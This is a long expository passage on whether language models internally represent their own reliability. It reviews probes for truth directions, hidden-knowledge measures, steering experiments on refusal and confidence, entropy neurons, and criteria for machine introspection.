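Adding one instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's error rate. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so it had learned just as much about the world and its own limits. Without the instruction, o4-mini looks more knowledgeable than GPT-5-mini but much less reliable. When both models answer almost every question, their scores are nearly the same, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead.

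The change also shows that GPT-5-mini has some information about which questions it is likely to get wrong, and that it uses this information when nobody tells it to guess. With the plain questions, it was right on 43% of those it answered. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so the extra answers were right about 9% of the time. (This is approximate, because the model may also have changed some of its earlier answers.) If it had declined questions at random, the extra answers should have been right about 43% of the time too.

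o4-mini may lack this information, or it may have it and answer anyway because its post-training rewarded guessing. We can't tell which from its outputs, because either could produce a high error rate.

GPT-5-mini's well-placed refusals are also ambiguous. The model may have estimated its chance of being right on each question, or it may have learned that questions about obscure people and minor dates usually call for a refusal. Both would produce similar figures on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini has also had extensive post-training, so its refusals don't show whether the information they rely on came from next-token training.

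## Probes that look for correctness in hidden states

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can look in its hidden states for information about its reliability that isn't in its answers. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is right. Such probes often score well, but experiments from 2026 suggest that much of what they detect is also available from the question, the wording of the answer or the model's output probabilities.

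### How to train and judge a probe

To build a probe for correctness, researchers ask a model thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong against a key. They run the model over each question and answer, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then train the probe to predict the marks from the hidden states, using some of the questions, and test it on the rest. The model's parameters stay fixed.

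Most probes are linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average hidden state from each one, multiply each remaining number by a weight, and add up the results. If $\tilde h$ is the hidden state after the subtraction and $w$ is the list of weights, the probe's output is

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\tilde h}}.$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the sum measures how far a hidden state lies along it. Researchers call the direction a **truth direction** if it separates true statements from false ones.

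Some researchers use a small neural network instead. It can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but it can also do more computation of its own, so its success is weaker evidence about what the model has computed.

A probe's success on new questions shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label. Testing whether the model uses that information when it writes requires interventions. The information may also have little to do with truth. For example, a probe can score well by recognising history questions if the model gets most of them wrong, or by measuring answer length if wrong answers tend to be longer. It may also just recover the model's output probabilities.

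Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score available from a simple description of the input, such as the words it contains. The ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The probe's share of the range between them is

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe accuracy of 0.97 covers 94% of the range between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.49 and the ceiling is 1, but none of it if the floor is also 0.97. Garg made this comparison for published probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status from hidden states with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' scores are not evidence that the chatbot had inferred anything about its users.

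### Truth directions

In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, as described in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026), adds "True" to one copy of a text and "False" to another, then searches for a direction that scores the two copies consistently. If one copy scores 0.9, the other should score 0.1. However, any property that flips between the two copies can satisfy this condition, even if it isn't truth.

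In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe using statements labelled true or false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that they gave these statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, to check that it hadn't just learned facts about particular topics. The network could distinguish true statements from false ones. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, claims more than the experiment showed, because the researchers supplied the false statements rather than having the models generate them.

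Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that language models represent truth as a linear direction in their hidden states, and that a direction learned from one set of statements often separates true from false in another. Garg re-examined their results by training classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in the statements. These classifiers had accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99 on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth.

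The transfer results hold up better. When Garg trained the text classifiers on number statements and tested them on Spanish–English translations, they scored at chance (0.49), while the published probes had reached 0.97. When he trained them on statements about cities and tested them on negated translations, they scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99. The hidden states therefore contain something related to truth that can't be detected from the wording alone.

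Other probes have had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis and colleagues studied this kind of failure layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training a linear probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

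A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | City and country match? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

Matching and truth agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early-layer probes detect surface features. In the middle layers, probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the negated ones, so the model had apparently combined the match with the "not" by those layers.

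Statements that require a calculation, such as "37 + 15 = 52" or a count of how many of five cities are in Germany, became readable in even deeper layers than statements about where cities are. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the truth directions, and sometimes helped probes transfer to other factual tasks. A single truth direction from a single layer is therefore a poor summary of what a model represents. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also found that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors.

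### Errors in a model's own answers

Whether a model's own answer is right matters more to users. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues let the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely, and looked for the tokens at which a probe could best detect errors.

In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", the part that determines whether the answer is right. Earlier studies had usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. The table gives AUROC for post-trained Mistral 7B on trivia, on sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics:

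| Detector | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe, last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe on the question's last token, read before the model had written anything, did about as well as the one on the reply's last token. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is for the model rather than the answer it gives. For post-trained Llama 3 8B, the answer-token probe had a smaller advantage, scoring 0.83 on trivia compared with 0.79 for the lowest output score.

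Other probes could predict what kind of error a model tends to make on a question, such as repeating one wrong answer or giving many different ones. This would be useful because repeated sampling can't expose an error that a model makes every time.

A probe trained to detect errors on one dataset worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise it did no better than the output probabilities, and sometimes worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. But the probes would also transfer poorly if each had learned cues specific to its own dataset.

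In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict a different target, semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning across many samples. In the earlier example, with 35 answers that mean Paris, 10 that mean Rome and 5 that mean Berlin, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all 50 agreed. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy from hidden states without repeated sampling, and its training needs no answer key. But it measures uncertainty, not correctness, so like repeated sampling it can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

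Bhandari and colleagues (November 2026) tried to remove dataset-specific cues. They trained probes on three post-trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. After each of a model's answers to a trivia question they added the word "True" or "False", and the probe had to predict whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word could predict the label by itself. The researchers then tested the probes on two other question sets without retraining, and compared them with conventional probes that predicted correctness directly:

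| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, conventional | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new labels helped in five of the six comparisons. On the original trivia questions, the conventional probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if those probes relied on cues that don't carry over to other data.

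These probes were small neural networks, which can combine two cues that are useless separately, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. For example, if short answers are usually right, a network can learn that "True" is appropriate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. A linear probe can't combine cues this way, so its results are clearer evidence. The type of linear probe that was most accurate on the training questions had a transfer AUROC of 0.56 to 0.70. Some signal appears to carry over between sets of factual questions, but it is far too weak for a general detector of falsehoods.

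### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A probe may detect that an answer is probably wrong without any information about which answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring answers separates right ones from wrong ones. If $A$ is the set of right answers to a question and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, then

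$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with score}(a) > \text{score}(w)}{|A|\times|W|}.$$

The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. A model has **hidden knowledge** if a score based on its internal calculations gives a higher $K$ than any score based on its outputs. Each comparison is between answers to the same question, so recognising easy questions does not raise a probe's $K$.

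In one example, the question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Output probability | Model's probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
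| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers first, so it has perfect knowledge by this definition. But it gives "Volvo", one of those answers, a probability of only 8%, which would badly mislead anyone who took its probabilities at face value.

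The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them. No person or thing in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe couldn't learn the relevant facts itself. On average across three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based score. This increase is relative, so if the output-based score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

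On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to those samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions. The models seemed to contain information that identified an answer they almost never produced.

Luck could account for some of these cases, which make up 9% of all questions and about 16% of those on which every sample was wrong. With only five wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first 17% of the time. The Volvo question had four wrong candidates, but questions about authors probably have many more, so luck is a much less likely explanation for them. The wider gap in $K$ is stronger evidence because it held for every model and every type of question.

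Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the list had always included the right answer, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues used three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The last score did best in every case, and it explains why Llama's gap was so small. Some of the knowledge that seems hidden when a model writes an answer can therefore be detected by asking the model to check one.

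The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the output-based scores did not. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) partly answers this objection. Its linear models estimated economic statistics from hidden states, often more accurately than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear models trained on other statistics could also beat the written answers, without any labelled examples of the statistic being estimated.

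### What hidden states add to the outputs

A fairer test would train a classifier on everything visible outside the model, then measure how much adding the hidden states improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, October 2026) did this with the post-trained models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open recall task, a model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to write its catalogue number. They counted a response as an error if it contained a catalogue number that doesn't exist. The other task was ordinary multiple choice.

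Their baseline drew on five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the question, and a group of signals that included output probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They trained a separate classifier on each kind, then trained another to combine the five scores. Finally they added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and tested both versions on the same questions. The increase in AUROC measures what the hidden states add:

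| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Qwen, multiple choice, whole reply in baseline | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
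| Llama, multiple choice, whole reply in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The last two rows correct an omission in the original multiple-choice baseline, which contained the text of the chosen option but not the rest of the model's reply. Qwen usually wrote a single letter, so adding the whole reply made little difference. For Llama, which usually wrote an explanation, it cut the gain from hidden states by about a third. Some of the information that the hidden states had seemed to add was therefore already in the text of Llama's explanations.

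The gains look much larger against a weaker baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the output probabilities and the other sampling signals, the multiple-choice baselines fell to 0.57 for Qwen and 0.56 for Llama. The apparent gains rose to 0.26 for Qwen, about nine times the original figure, and to 0.22 for Llama, nearly four times the original.

The tiny gains on open recall need careful interpretation. The same catalogue number could appear in both the training and test questions, and a classifier given only the number reached 0.983 for Qwen. It could have learned which invented numbers the model tends to produce, which would not help with a new number. The baseline was also so close to 1 that there was little room for improvement. The gains are much more similar when measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, at 14% for both models on open recall, and 16%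 and 17% on multiple choice with the whole reply in the baseline.

On multiple choice, the probe alone beat the whole baseline for both models, and it needed one run of the model instead of several samples. The study is evidence against the hidden states holding much extra information, but it doesn't count against using them to measure confidence with little compute.

Another paper's conclusion changed with its baseline. An early version, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), reported that selecting answers with a direction in the hidden states, calculated from 50 labelled questions, gave the right option far more often than using the models' own probabilities. For Gemma 2 2B on school science questions, accuracy rose from 44% to 67%. But the baseline scored each option by the probability of its text, which depends on its wording as well as on whether it is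 right. The revised version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reports that the direction does worse than the best results from letting the models choose a lettered option, except on TruthfulQA.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap between hidden states and output confidence on ordinary text, using a probe whose target was the loss at each token. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top token and the overall size of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. Controlling for the entropy of the prediction as well reduced GPT-2's correlation to 0.211.

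If a model's probabilities were exactly right, the entropy of its prediction would equal its expected loss, and a probe could not improve on that estimate. The probe signal that remains after the controls may therefore reflect errors in the probabilities, or details of the prediction that one or two summary figures miss. This signal was of some use on question-answering tasks, where a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed. However, a token can have a high loss without making a statement false, so the 60% figure may not apply to probes for factual correctness.

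If a probe can read a model's confidence from its hidden states, those states represent uncertainty and so hold some information about reliability, even if a user could have measured the same confidence from the outputs. This overlap with the outputs does weaken the claim that models have hidden knowledge.

### Hard questions and coming refusals

A probe can also succeed by recognising difficult questions. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model worked through logic puzzles in writing, and Kirin used a probe to try to predict from its hidden states whether its answer would be right.

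In Kirin's earlier tests, the probe used the text up to the line headed "final answer". An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might only have been checking a finished answer. The new test used the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any answer that had already reached a conclusion. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

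But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities plus simple facts about each puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something besides difficulty. A second language model, trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text, did about as well, so much of the signal was in what the first model had already written. The same test gave no clear result on school mathematics problems or on another version of the model.

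Refusals may be easier to predict than correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) read the hidden state after the question and before the first word of the answer. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure facts, nearly all the facts unknown to the model would have been recent, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the year.

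Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. The probe was more accurate at distinguishing questions the model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right, the probe had an advantage of only 2.4 points over all the questions, and it did 2.5 points worse than the best classifier on obscure facts.

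This difference makes sense because a refusal is something the model is about to write, and the hidden state that Kazei read largely determines the first word, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on facts outside the model. A readable refusal doesn't show that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. It never declined an obscure older question, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

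### Base models and post-trained models

Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in Kazei's study. On two public sets of factual questions, its correctness probe beat the question features by 21 to 25 points. When Kazei moved the probe between question sets without retraining, it kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. The clearest correctness signal in the study may therefore have come partly from post-training, though with only three models this is a guess.

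Next-token training can produce such signals without that help, since Orgad and colleagues saw the same general pattern in the base versions of Mistral and Llama. But it doesn't do so reliably. When Carmichael compared Pythia base models, the correlation that remained after the controls was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six configurations. It was only about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, although the largest of the three had 3.5 times as many parameters as the smallest.

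Carmichael traced how this happened using saved copies of Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B from different stages of training. The two models have hidden states of the same width, and both had the signal at the earliest stage measured. The 1B model still had it at the end, but the 1.4B model, one of the three with 24 layers and 16 heads, lost it while its predictions continued to improve. Nobody has explained why that configuration should matter, and two of the three models are versions of Pythia 1.4B, so the cause could be something else. The result is still consistent with the training objective, because a model can get better at predicting text without keeping a separate, easily readable record of where its predictions are likely to fail.

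## Whether models use the signals that probes find

Even when a probe can read a signal from the hidden states, the model may produce its answer without using it. To test this, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. These experiments show that models use some signals about their own limits, especially whether a name is familiar. Other signals predict truth well but have little influence on the answer.

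### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose $h$ is a hidden state and $v$ is a direction that a probe has found, scaled to length 1. A researcher can add the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, which is called steering, or remove it:

$$h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), $v$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 2, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ gives (5, 4), and removing the component of $h$ along $v$ gives (0, 4). The model then continues its calculation from the changed state.

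Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations can disrupt the model whatever the vector's direction, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If adding a "truth" vector changes 40% of the answers and adding a random one changes 35%, most of the effect is not specific to truth. A careful experiment also includes questions that the truth vector should not affect, since adding it may just make the model say "yes" more often.

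Adding a direction to the hidden state may change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because the addition can push the state to values it never takes on ordinary text. Removing a direction may change nothing even if the model does use it, because other directions can carry the same information. The evidence that a model uses a direction is strongest when adding it and removing it both have the expected effect.

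### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises the person or thing a question is about. They sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features were active mainly on names the model could recall facts about, and others mainly on names it could not.

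The researchers then steered the chat version of the model. Adding an unknown-name feature made it refuse questions about famous people and things, while adding a known-name feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones instead of declining to answer. Randomly chosen features did not produce the same rise in refusals. The unknown-name features also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer.

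The chat model produced the refusals, but the dictionary came from the base model. So next-token training had already taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, without any token or output reserved for this. Post-training seems to have connected that distinction to refusal.

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained assistant, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When a user asks the assistant a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, but "known answer" features suppress them if the name in the question is familiar to the model. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, this suppression lets the model answer with the fact it recalls, basketball. When the question is about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the "can't answer" features stay active and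 the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features anyway, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

Recognising a name and recalling a particular fact are partly separate steps, so one can succeed when the other fails. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall a correct title, so it gave a plausible one from the same field.

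The following scores are invented to show how this works. Suppose refusal starts with a score of 4, a familiar name subtracts 5, and the model gives whichever response has the highest score:

| Question | Refusal | Best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, known fact | −1 | 8 | Correct answer |
| Unfamiliar name | 4 | 2 | Refusal |
| Familiar name, missing fact | −1 | 2 | Invented answer |

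The last two rows differ only in how familiar the name is. The best answer is equally weak in both, but the difference in familiarity is enough to change a refusal into a false statement.

This mechanism tracks the limits of the model's knowledge only crudely. It depends on whether a name is familiar, while users need to know whether the model has the particular fact they asked for. The mechanism could also explain GPT-5-mini's well-placed refusals on SimpleQA. But Anthropic's account is based on a few examples and a simplified copy of the model that only approximates its calculations. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

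### Neurons that lower confidence

Base models also have neurons that adjust how confident a prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network, and it adds a fixed direction to the hidden state in proportion to its activation.

Entropy neurons, the first kind, write in directions that the output matrix almost ignores, so they barely affect any token's score directly. But just before the output matrix, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Write the hidden state as $u + n$, where $u$ is the part the output matrix $W$ responds to and $n$ is a perpendicular part it ignores. Apart from a constant, the scores are

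$$\frac{W(u+n)}{\sqrt{|u|^2+|n|^2}} = \frac{Wu}{\sqrt{|u|^2+|n|^2}}.$$

Making $n$ larger shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature and keeps the tokens in the same order. If $n$ grows from zero to three-quarters of the size of $u$, every score shrinks by 20%. In the example about Australia's capital, the probability of "Canberra" would fall from 0.89 to 0.83 and that of "Sydney" would rise from 0.10 to 0.14.

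To test this, the researchers fixed each neuron's activity at its average value, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the rescaling constant removed most of the entropy neurons' effect, so most of the effect had come through the rescaling. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. In repeated passages, where a model can predict the next token by copying, some of these neurons became active and kept the model's confidence down, which limits the loss when the repetition unexpectedly stops.

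The second kind, token frequency neurons, move a prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. When the context gives little information about the next token, a model can rely on those frequencies, as the calibrated predictor that ignores context always does.

These neurons are good evidence that next-token training teaches models to control their uncertainty, because this control affects the loss at every token. But the experiments don't show that the neurons respond differently to ignorance and chance.

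### A truth direction that the answer bypasses

It is more doubtful that models use truth directions. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these beliefs as more true with the persona than without it.

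Removing the truth directions undid only 0% to 13% of the change that the persona caused in the answers. If the answers depended on those directions, removing them should have undone most of that change. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%, undoing 13% of that effect would lower the share only to about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A signal can therefore closely match a model's answers while contributing little to how the model chooses them. The results were similar when models wrote full sentences.

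Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and the experiments tested only linear probes. The models may still use information about truth that is spread over other directions, or encoded in a way a weighted sum can't capture. The persona is also an unusual test, because a good predictor of text by a scholar in 1500 has to represent what that scholar believed, and that representation could guide the answer without using a direction for what is actually true. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these particular directions to detect lies or control models, but weaker evidence that models ignore truth altogether.

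### Refusal and confidence as separate signals

A model may also represent whether a question is answerable without using that information to decide when to decline. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two types. Yet the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones. The unanswerable questions it tried to answer lay slightly further along the "unanswerable" direction than those it declined. The test did not involve steering the model, but it seems unlikely that the signal governed its refusals. Many of the unanswerable questions were hypothetical or matters of opinion, so the probe may have recognised a type of question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

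Steering experiments on confidence give a more positive result. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes a test by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Steering Gemma models along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often they withheld an answer.

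So those models were using a confidence signal, but not the most accurate one they had. As a possible remedy, Miao and Ungar use steering to bring a model's stated confidence closer to what a probe of its accuracy indicates. This correction is applied from outside the model and depends on a probe trained on labelled answers.

Tran studied how confidence changes over a conversation. A model answered a factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong, or supplied a right or wrong answer. Four measures of confidence often moved differently on the same turns. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

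| Measure | Change after the user's message |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Often rose on the same turns |
| Probability of "True" when judging the answer | Barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer |
| Probe trained on first answers | Rose when the answer stayed wrong and when it changed to the right one |

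A truth probe's score should not rise when a wrong answer stays wrong. Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model is sticking to. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B after the answers were cleaned up, but it did not hold on new questions in four other models. Tran did not change any hidden states, so the study cannot show whether any of the four signals affects the answers.

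In this study, the model's own signals did little to correct its mistakes. Of 81 wrong answers that survived one repeated question, further repetition corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model could abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had kept getting right. Its refusals therefore carried some information about its errors, but they also lost many correct answers.

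The gap between report and behaviour also appears outside factual questions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of finding a direction to steer along. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A model's description of itself may therefore be a poor guide to the signals that control its behaviour, even when steering can change both the description and the behaviour.

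### What counts as introspection

A model that says "I'm not sure" may be describing its internal state, or repeating what people usually say about that kind of question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must affect the report through the model's internal processing, so the model can't just infer its state from text it has already written. The report must also come from the model's representation of that state, rather than directly from the state itself. If steering makes a model say "love" when someone asks what it is thinking about, the model may not meet this last condition, because steering may only have made that word more likely.

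In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply two similar conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. The first requires the report to depend on information in the hidden states that an observer could not get from the input. The second requires the model to represent something about its own representations. For comparison, they describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. Such a program could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

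Song, Lederman and colleagues propose another test of privileged access in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. To pass, a model must learn about itself by a method more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature setting. They appeared to meet a looser definition of introspection but failed this test.

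For knowledge of facts, the evidence is mixed on whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own errors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states that different models produced for the same questions. On standard tests, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. The researchers suggest that models get so many of the same questions right that any knowledge a model alone has about its own correctness is hard to detect. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models were slightly better at predicting their own successes than other models were.

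In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. One model predicted what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model, trained on records of the first model's behaviour, made the same predictions. The first model predicted itself more accurately. As Singh and colleagues point out, the researchers had trained it for this task, and it may have succeeded by running through the situation and reporting the result. If so, it had privileged access to its behaviour without representing its own representations.

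### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments in which models predicted labels calculated from their own hidden states. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, the prompt gave labeled sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, and the model had to label new sentences. The labels came from directions in the hidden states, but those directions also reflected what the sentences meant, so a model could learn the pattern from the sentences' meaning.

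To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues trained the probe that defined the labels on randomly shuffled data. The labels still described a real direction in the hidden states, but one unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. For another version of the labels, classifiers that saw only the input tokens' vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models.

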